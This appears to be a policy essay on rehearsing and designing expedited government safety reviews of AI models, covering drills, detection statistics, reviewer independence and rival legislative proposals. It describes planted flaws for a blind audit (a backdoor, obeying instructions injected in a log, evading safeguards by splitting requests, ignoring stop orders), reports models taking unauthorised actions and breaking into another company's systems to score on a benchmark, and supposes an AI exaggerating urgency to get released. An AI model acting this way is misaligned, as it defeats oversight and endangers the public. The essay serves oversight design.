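| Unannounced live run | Tested if officials have to act on the verdict | Tested | Tested against the planted flaws |

Advance notice lets people update their plans and clear their diaries, which is useful preparation but makes the drill a poor measure of speed. In the earlier example of two teams with 12 routine reviews a year, both teams are busy on 30 per cent of days, so about three surprise drills in ten would start with nobody free. On the same budget assumptions, a live run would cost about $650,000, plus the cost of preparing the flawed model. Of that $650,000, $500,000 is for computing power and the rest is eight days' pay for 12 people.

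### What governments have rehearsed for AI

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. OpenAI and Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, participants tested a draft playbook for working together on such incidents. CISA credits about 150 specialists from the two exercises with shaping the final version.

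Both exercises were about responding to incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives concerning response plans and information sharing. The first exercise, according to the scope quoted in SecurityWeek, was limited to incidents that threaten the security of an AI system or connected systems and disrupt its behaviour enough to require intervention. A new model that works as designed and is waiting for approval would fall outside that scope.

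Later exercises simulated decisions at the level of ministers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players acted as the top committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. The research organisation RAND ran it, so it was not strictly a government exercise.

RAND's European branch then developed exercises with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally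 capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

The officials could not reliably assess FlowGPT themselves and had to depend on what its developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold. Their priorities afterwards included agreed thresholds and independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. This supports the case for standing review teams, but only mildly, because the organisers wrote the scenario and one of them, AISI, is the kind of body the officials concluded they needed.

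These exercises began with a model already in use or a crisis already under way, so none of them rehearsed a release review. Adding one round to the European scenario would be enough to include one. FlowGPT's developer could offer a new model to repair the attacked networks, and the players would have 10 days to decide whether to connect it. They would also face a conflict of interest, because in the scenario their own government had funded the company.

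*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also places exercises after the event. Chinese emergency law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and a national standards committee has applied these phases to generative AI. The paper suggests regular tabletop exercises in the recovery phase, replaying past incidents and near misses so that staff remember the lessons. But officials could also rehearse the security assessment that China requires before the release of public AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, although its criteria mostly concern content, discrimination and individual rights.

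The gap seems to be international. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, assesses 24 countries and lists emergency response and cross-border exercises among the areas with particularly evident gaps. It uses public information up to the end of August, so it would miss any secret drills. The American framework for testing new models is unpublished, so it could also provide for rehearsals without outsiders knowing.

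### A blind audit as a model for a live run

Anthropic's 2025 blind auditing experiment came closer to a live run than any of these exercises. Anthropic trained an objective into a model and gave four teams a limited time to find it, and three of them succeeded.

The organisers of a blind audit know the right answer, so they can tell that a team has failed if it reports nothing unusual, however thorough its report looks. This is an advantage over an ordinary review, after which nobody can count the flaws that the reviewers missed.

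A government could adapt the design to the network-defence model. With the developer's help, the organisers might prepare a copy with four flaws:

- it leaves a hidden way in when it repairs one particular kind of server;
- it obeys instructions that an intruder has placed in a log file;
- its safeguards fail when a request for an attack is split across several files;
- it keeps working after an operator tells it to stop, but only during very long tasks.

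Only the developer can train flaws like these into a closed model, so some of its employees have to know the answers. Those employees should not respond to the reviewers' questions. The organisers also need to isolate the flawed copy and delete it afterwards, or the drill could put a sabotaged model into real use.

Drills should test different levels of access. One team might only send prompts, while another also examines the training data and the model's internals. If only the second team finds the backdoor, it may simply have been better or luckier, so the government would need to repeat the comparison with other teams and flaws. If the result holds, the government knows what to ask for in its access agreements.

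Reviewers who are sure that a model contains a flaw will keep looking until they find one. In a real review, they don't know whether there is a flaw, and they have to decide when to stop. Organisers should therefore run some drills on models with no planted flaw, and tell reviewers beforehand that they will do so.

### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

British pandemic planning has a much longer record of exercises, and it shows what can go wrong after a good one. Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 participants from national and local government, the health service and six prisons. They worked from their usual offices where possible and communicated by telephone and email. The exercise included four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that could infect half the population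 and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) called Britain's command structures a sound basis but its plans, policies and capability "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. Some organisations came to the exercise without plans, or with plans so new that staff had not trained with them, even though the planning team had been in contact with potential participants since January.

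Two of the weaknesses would also matter in an AI drill. Local groups depended on outside specialists, for instance to plan for excess deaths, and the organisers doubted that the same few people could support several groups at once. An AI drill with only one review would not show whether two reviews were relying on the same reserve experts. The exercise also had no live news coverage, and participants took key decisions without considering how the public might react. Officials who wait eight days in an AI drill without news coverage might not wait that long if television news were showing hospitals closing.

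The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete in June 2020, more than three and a half years after the exercise and past a 2018 deadline. The unfinished work included plans for extra capacity in health and social care. Officials had paused much of it to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, but the inquiry thought they would have missed the deadline anyway. The inquiry also heard of at least 32 events since 2009 that had pulled civil contingency staff away from other priorities.

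The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that exercises and their reports had become "an end in themselves". It judged that Britain would have been far better prepared for COVID-19 if officials had acted on earlier exercises. It still recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the design. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* also call for a public report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what.

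### Exercise Pegasus

The next big test was Exercise Pegasus, held on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. It simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The three days covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage. The choice of virus suggests that planners had heeded the criticism that Britain's preparations focused too narrowly on flu.

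Pegasus was much larger than Cygnus, with 6,000 professionals in each phase. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Finn, a Conservative, objected that separate days with weeks between them could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The minister, Baroness Anderson, replied that part of the purpose was to make sure the right people knew each other, which had been a problem during COVID-19. An AI safety review is easier to rehearse realistically than a pandemic, because a live run of an eight-day review can take the full eight days, including the night shifts.

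In the same debate, Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, said the local bodies that plan for emergencies had reported being clearer about their roles after Pegasus but lacking the money to keep the staff they had trained for it.

Three months after the last live day was the end of January 2026. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last live day. The government can argue that the exercise had not ended, because it had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. It also used early findings in the strategy, which is better than waiting for the report. But if a review team took a year to publish its lessons, it would be applying them to models several generations newer than the one in the drill.

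### Measures for a review drill

Officials had completed 8 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, or 36 per cent, by June 2020. A review drill should produce the same kind of figure after one year, along with three other figures that are available immediately.

**Time to verdict** should run from the minister's request to a signed decision. Starting the clock only when the model is connected leaves out the time spent getting access. Recording the time of each step shows which steps took longest.

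**The share of planted flaws that reviewers find** is the estimate of d. Reviewers should get credit only for flaws they describe well enough for the developer to repair. A general remark that the model sometimes behaves oddly should not count, because it would not help a minister.

Drill organisers need to count false alarms because a team could find every planted flaw by objecting to every model. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and reviewers flag 45 per cent of these but also 20 per cent of sound models. They would give 9 correct warnings and 196 false ones. Fewer than one warning in 20 would be right, and officials would soon ignore the warnings. Reviewers who flag an unaltered model may have found a real flaw, so somebody should investigate the alarm before counting it as false.

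Someone outside the review team should check how many recommendations have been carried out after a year. Teams can improve this figure by recommending only easy things, so the next drill should test the same weakness again. If the accounts expired in March and the team reported a repair in June, the organisers can check in September whether the accounts open.

### What four planted flaws can prove

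Suppose the reviewers find three of the four flaws in the network-defence model. It is tempting to report a detection rate of 75 per cent. But if each flaw has the same chance d of being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least three is

4d³(1 − d) + d⁴

This is about 5 per cent when d is 0.25, so a team that finds only a quarter of flaws would do this well in about one drill in 20. The table gives the range of detection rates compatible with each result. It excludes rates that would produce a result at least that good, or at least that bad, less than 5 per cent of the time.

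| Flaws found | Compatible detection rates |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 47% to 100% |
| 3 of 4 | 25% to 99% |
| 2 of 4 | 10% to 90% |
| 1 of 4 | 1% to 75% |
| 0 of 4 | 0% to 53% |

In the earlier cost example, an 8-day review had to catch at least 27 per cent of serious flaws to be worth the delay. Finding three of four flaws in a drill falls just short of establishing that a team meets this threshold, so it would have to find all four. The expedited review in that example caught 45 per cent of flaws and was clearly worth running, but a team with that catch rate would find at most one of four flaws in 39 per cent of drills. A finance ministry could therefore close a useful team after one unlucky drill.

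Estimating the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch to within about 20 percentage points takes roughly 24 flaws, and getting to within 10 takes nearly 100. With two drills a year and four flaws in each, planting 24 would take three years. By then the models, the tests and some of the reviewers would have changed. Planting more flaws in one model is quicker, but finding one may lead a reviewer to the next, so they provide less information than the same number in separate models.

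Adding more teams does not solve this problem either. In Anthropic's experiment, four teams looked for the same objective, so the result shows how easy that objective was to find, and all four might have missed a different one.

Even 100 planted flaws would all be flaws that somebody had thought of, and real ones may be harder to find or different. Developers could help by supplying old, unreleased versions of models in which they had accidentally discovered serious, still unpublished problems. Reviewers would then be looking for flaws that the developers had not anticipated.

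## What would make an expedited review credible

The fourth premise in the case for preparation is that leaders will use a fast review once they have one. For that to happen, ministers have to believe that the review will finish in time, and the public and rival governments have to believe that it could end in refusal. An approval that was never in doubt gives the public no information about safety. Rival governments are deciding whether to wait for their own reviewers, and if they expect every emergency review to end in approval, they will treat the start of one as the start of a deployment.

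Reviewers can earn a reputation for finishing on time fairly quickly. Suppose a team completes 12 routine reviews in a year, all by the promised day. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, this record is consistent with a late rate of up to 22 per cent. After three such years, that upper limit falls to 8 per cent.

A reputation for willingness to refuse takes much longer to build. In the earlier cost example, 2 per cent of models had a serious flaw and an ordinary review caught 60 per cent of those. At 12 reviews a year, an honest team would refuse a model about once every seven years. Until its first refusal, its record of refusals would look the same as that of a team that approves everything. Reviewers therefore need to publish evidence that accumulates faster, such as the repairs they required before a release, the launches that were rescheduled as a result, and the share of planted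 flaws they found in drills.

### A published minimum and a refusal that counts

The minimum should list the checks every expedited review must include, the least testing each requires, and the results that stop a release. A government can publish this list without revealing any test questions. Once the list is public, a minister who wants to skip the conduct tests has to do so openly.

The United States, by contrast, has kept its federal testing framework secret, which leaves American allies guessing along with everyone else outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information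 on AI Testing Framework*. Even if the framework contains a minimum, outsiders could not use the executive order to enforce it, because the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

An approval is better evidence of safety when reviewers have the power to refuse a release. In the same cost example, an expedited review catches 45 per cent of serious flaws. If it never rejects a sound model and every refusal stands, a model that passes has a 1.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, down from 2 per cent. If leaders quietly overrule four refusals in five, a model released after review has a 1.8 per cent chance, so the public learns almost nothing from the review. People who can't see how often leaders overrule reviewers have reason to assume the worse figure.

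Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on the findings of the Commerce Department's testing centre, as Transformer noted in July. The government stopped a model in June, which Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes as the first such order to an AI company, but the people who made the decision had not tested the model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described the administration as "fumbling toward using ever more drastic levers of state power". When officials use their power this unpredictably, people have little reason to believe that a future review could end in a reasoned refusal.

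No government is likely to give its technical staff an absolute veto during a national emergency. A weaker rule might be enough, under which the reviewers' refusal stands unless a named minister overrides it in writing, informs the legislature within days, and publishes the reviewers' reasons once it is safe. The government should count an override as a waiver, so that it appears in the same public record.

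### Who CAISSI's staff answer to

In an emergency, the government may want a model more than its developer does, so reviewers need protection from both. Reviewers at CAISSI seem to have weak protection from the government.

The main recent account is an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November 2026. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a general statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers,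 and would keep the country in the lead.

A month earlier, in October, Reuters had relayed a report of a similar change: three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and answer to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The same report said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before.

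The official has a point, since the centre's tests had little influence in June and reviewers who work near the president could deliver a verdict the same day. Working that close to the president would make their review more credible to leaders but less credible to everyone else. The government could get the benefit without the drawback by giving reviewers direct access to the White House while making it hard for the White House to edit their findings or fire them.

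There are few such safeguards now. The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, which Transformer attributes partly to hostility toward his former employer, Anthropic. When the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy in August, it deleted a commitment that scientific findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The article is about the Census Bureau and doesn't mention CAISSI, but the policy applies to every agency in the department.

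The halt to the centre's public reports is less complete than it first appeared. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described it in June as a pause while officials carried out the executive order. But the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026), in a letter to Lutnick, cited an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the centre and AISI published together in July, which found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The centre can therefore still publish unfavourable results about a Chinese model, though a harder test of its independence would be publishing them about an American model that the White House wanted to use.

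A law could protect the centre's role and budget, and perhaps move it out of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered other departments because Commerce's job of promoting growth may conflict with safety. One option is the Pentagon, but moving the centre there would not help if the Pentagon were the party asking for the model. The Federation of American Scientists points to a different weakness in the executive order, which lets the director of the NSA both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. The federation proposes assessment by federally funded research centres, which would add a second opinion but leave the final decision with federal agencies.

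Companies could also end up supervising themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body might resist a reckless minister, but it would depend on the companies whose models it judged.

### A provisional release that can end

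Reviewers who can only approve or refuse will face pressure to approve everything. A provisional release gives them a third choice, but it should be available only after the model has passed the minimum checks. If the government uses a provisional release to start using the model before then, it has granted a waiver.

In the network-defence case, reviewers might allow the model onto 100 of the 1,000 servers for 14 days. It would propose repairs, and engineers would test each one before installing it. Even after the earlier 300 clean test jobs, the model might still break its orders in as many as 1 job in 100. At that rate, with one job per server, the government should expect about one violation on 100 servers instead of ten on all 1,000. The trial would also show reviewers how the model behaves on a real network, which no laboratory test can do. As Pandemrix showed, some harms are too rare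 to appear before wide use, so monitoring should continue after the limits are lifted.

The end date is credible only if the government could manage without the model when that date arrives. If engineers have switched off the old defences by day 14, no minister will let the permission expire. The conditions should require the government to keep the old defences running, save a copy of any software before the model changes it, and rehearse withdrawing the model. Permission should lapse automatically unless somebody signs a renewal, because officials find it easier to let a temporary measure continue than to end one.

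### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals of June 2026

Two leading developers have proposed laws that differ on whether the reviewer could block a release and what would happen if it missed a deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* came out on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order. It recommends that Congress make CAISI permanent and, once the centre has enough staff and expertise, require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

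The best argument for this design is that it denies the government a power it could abuse. An administration that disliked a company could not keep its model off the market by failing it or by ignoring its application. A deadline also gives CAISI a reason to prepare. OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually, and a centre with about $15 million a year could not run a licensing system. Mandatory publication would still be a large change from the present secrecy.

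OpenAI's proposal also sets a stricter rule for federal agencies, which could not use any frontier system on government-owned computers until it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. In the network-defence case, if CAISI ran out of time, the developer could sell the model to hospitals and ports, but the ministries could not use it on their own computers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the evaluation must be favourable. It also describes no exception for emergencies, so a minister would need either a fast review or a waiver.

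Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, two days before the government forced it to shut off two of its own models. Anthropic (2026) wants independent evaluators to examine developers' models and their risk reports, and a government agency to be able to act on four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
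- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers these as options that legislators can combine, and accepts that they might start with lighter measures. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the aim as authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

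The case for such a power rests on irreversible harms. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), her analysis of OpenAI's plan. She writes that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release, and that liability doesn't undo a catastrophe. She considers OpenAI's system workable for most risks and weakest for the worst ones.

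Anthropic proposes restricting the agency to guard against abuse. The agency might have to sue rather than impose remedies itself, act only on the listed violations, and hold equally capable models to the same standard. If catastrophe were imminent, it could act immediately, but the measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

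These safeguards would have helped Anthropic in June, when it received a directive with no detailed explanation, but they also make the system slow. Most of the remedies apply to a model that is already deployed or to the developer's next one, so in a 10-day emergency the government would have to rely on the provisional measures. A court that checks whether the agency has treated a developer unfairly may also do little to restrain a government that is too eager to release a model, because nobody would sue if the developer and the minister both wanted to connect it.

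The two proposals also treat evaluators running out of time in opposite ways. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer would be free to release if CAISI failed to finish, while under Anthropic's, an evaluator's lack of time could itself be a violation. Any expedited review will face this issue, because somebody will say that eight days was too short. A published minimum would give a court a standard for judging that complaint.

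### If the review is unfinished on day 10

Khan's sharpest criticism is that automatic release means "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose CAISI has two teams, each review takes 20 working days, and the law allows 30. If six models arrive together, the teams finish two reviews by day 20 and the next two only by day 40. When the 30 days run out, four of the six models can be released without a completed evaluation. This could happen without any coordination, because developers often release models in quick succession to keep up with one another.

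An emergency would have the same effect, because two urgent reviews would usually interrupt at least one routine review, whose deadline would keep running. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match the number of models, or replacing automatic release with a limited extension. She also grants that OpenAI's design legitimately aims to keep a single government censor from deciding what companies may release.

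In the hypothetical case, the reviewers reach day 10 unable to explain some entries in the model's logs and ask for four more days. The table compares the possible defaults.

| Default | What happens on day 10 | Who has to sign something | How people could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The government connects the model | Nobody | The developer answers the reviewers' questions slowly |
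| Hold | The model stays out of use until the review ends | A minister who wants it sooner | Opponents of the release keep asking for more tests |
| One extension of four days, then hold | The model stays out of use until day 14 | The reviewers on day 10, and a minister who wants to go ahead without them after day 14 | Reviewers ask for the extension every time |

Four more days cost $80 million at the $20 million a day assumed earlier. If the log entries raise the chance of a serious flaw from 2 to 10 per cent, the expected loss rises from $600 million to $3 billion. The extension is then worth its cost if it raises the chance of finding the flaw by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 13 points without the log entries. Reviewers should therefore have to state in writing what they have found and what they intend to check.

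A limited extension followed by a hold seems best for this case. The minister gets a date, and the reviewers cannot postpone it twice. If they still have no answer on day 14, a minister can grant a waiver, but has to sign it and take responsibility for it. Under automatic release, no one would have to make that decision. The government could not release the model provisionally as a compromise, because the unexplained entries concern the model's conduct, which is part of the minimum.

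OpenAI's rule makes more sense for an ordinary launch, where an underfunded agency could delay a harmless product for months. Even there, the law could pause the deadline while reviewers wait for the developer, and give reviewers one extension if they are short of staff.

### If the fast lane becomes the normal lane

Once reviewers have shown they can finish in 8 days, every developer will ask why it should wait 25. There is some precedent for shorter reviews. The White House cut its review window from 90 days to 30, and AISI had 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary year.

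Routine reviews should keep some of the time savings. Most of the 17 days were saved without reducing testing, so there is no reason to add those back. The drawbacks are a shorter period for expert testing and a lower catch rate, which fell from 60 to 45 per cent in the invented example. With $600 million at stake, those 15 points are worth $90 million per model, so the shorter review is better only when each day of delay costs more than about $5.3 million. An emergency might easily exceed that. For a routine launch, where the public might lose $2 million a day by waiting for a slightly better model, the extra 17 days are worth having because they cost $34 million, less than the $90 million at which the higher catch rate is valued.

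A government can keep expedited review from becoming a way around full review by requiring a declared emergency for each use, and by making reviewers complete the remaining tests afterwards, while the release is still provisional. A developer can then release earlier, but it still has to go through the whole review, under restrictions it would have avoided by waiting.

### If readiness makes emergencies easier to declare

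Officials who have a fast procedure available may start using it when there is no emergency. In the invented figures, the country gains $110 million when an expedited review replaces a waiver in a real emergency. When officials use one for a routine launch, at $2 million a day, the country loses $56 million compared with the ordinary review. Two needless expedited reviews would cancel the benefit of using one in a real emergency. The calculation leaves out the routine reviews that each expedited review interrupts.

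The objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to the present arrangement. An American official who wants a model quickly doesn't have to declare anything, since the testing is voluntary and the order has no emergency procedure. Requiring a declaration would add an obstacle. The requirement works best if the official who declares the emergency isn't the one asking for the model, if the declaration expires after a few weeks, and if someone publishes a yearly count of declarations with the reasons for them. If legislators saw two or three doubtful cases on that list, they would know the procedure needs tightening.

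### If a rival will not wait

A state that believes it is about to lose a war may waive even an 8-day review, and by the rule used throughout this argument, it may be right to do so. The expedited review in the example prevents an expected loss of $270 million, so a waiver is the better choice once each day's delay costs more than about $34 million. Preparation can raise that limit but not remove it. If reviewers had already tested snapshots of the model and could run a 2-day core review that caught 20 per cent of serious flaws, the review would be worth running when delay costs up to $60 million a day.

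A rivalry raises the cost of delay, but it also raises the cost of a hidden flaw, because the rival's specialists will be looking for one. Leaders tend to count only the cost of delay. If the conflict triples both the daily cost and the possible loss, the 8-day review costs $480 million in delay and prevents an expected loss of $810 million, so it is still worth running. A waiver would be justified only if the cost of delay grew faster than the cost of failure, which is far from obvious for a model with administrator's rights on a country's networks.

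Leaders also act on what they think their rivals are doing. OpenAI expects AI systems that speed up AI research to increase the pressure on companies and countries. It warns that a lack of shared measurements could make this worse, and proposes that democratic countries develop common methods. That would do little about a hostile state, which can hide its tests and announce reviews that never take place. A published minimum and a record of refusals might persuade some rivals that waiting is safe, but nobody has shown that it would. In an extreme conflict the fourth premise probably fails, and preparation can at most ensure that the waiver has limits, a named author and an end date.

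### If an AI system gains from haste

Officials in a crisis will ask AI systems for advice, including about how urgent the situation is and whether to connect a new model. A misaligned system that would benefit from the release could exaggerate the danger of waiting. If hurried reviewers gave it some of the review work, it could also do that work badly. Anthropic has already used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluation, and OpenAI's blueprint recommends using AI to help carry out independent assessments.

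Recent incidents make the concern plausible but don't confirm it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs in July, 17 involving Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the solutions to a benchmark. In these cases the models were trying to complete a task or score well, not to create an emergency in order to be released. But a model that will break into another company's systems to get a better score should not have access to the software that scores it.

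Preparation lets people write the tests, the pass marks and the definition of an emergency without time pressure, which leaves fewer decisions for an AI adviser to influence during an emergency. The government can require evidence of the emergency that doesn't come from an AI system, such as reports directly from hospitals and ports. It can also bar the model being reviewed, and close relatives of it, from helping with the review. An older model from a different developer is a safer assistant, but it may share blind spots with the new one, so people should still check a random sample of its work.

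These precautions take time, and officials will want to drop them first when the deadline is close, so the published minimum should include them. If an AI system advises skipping one, reviewers should treat that advice as a finding to investigate.
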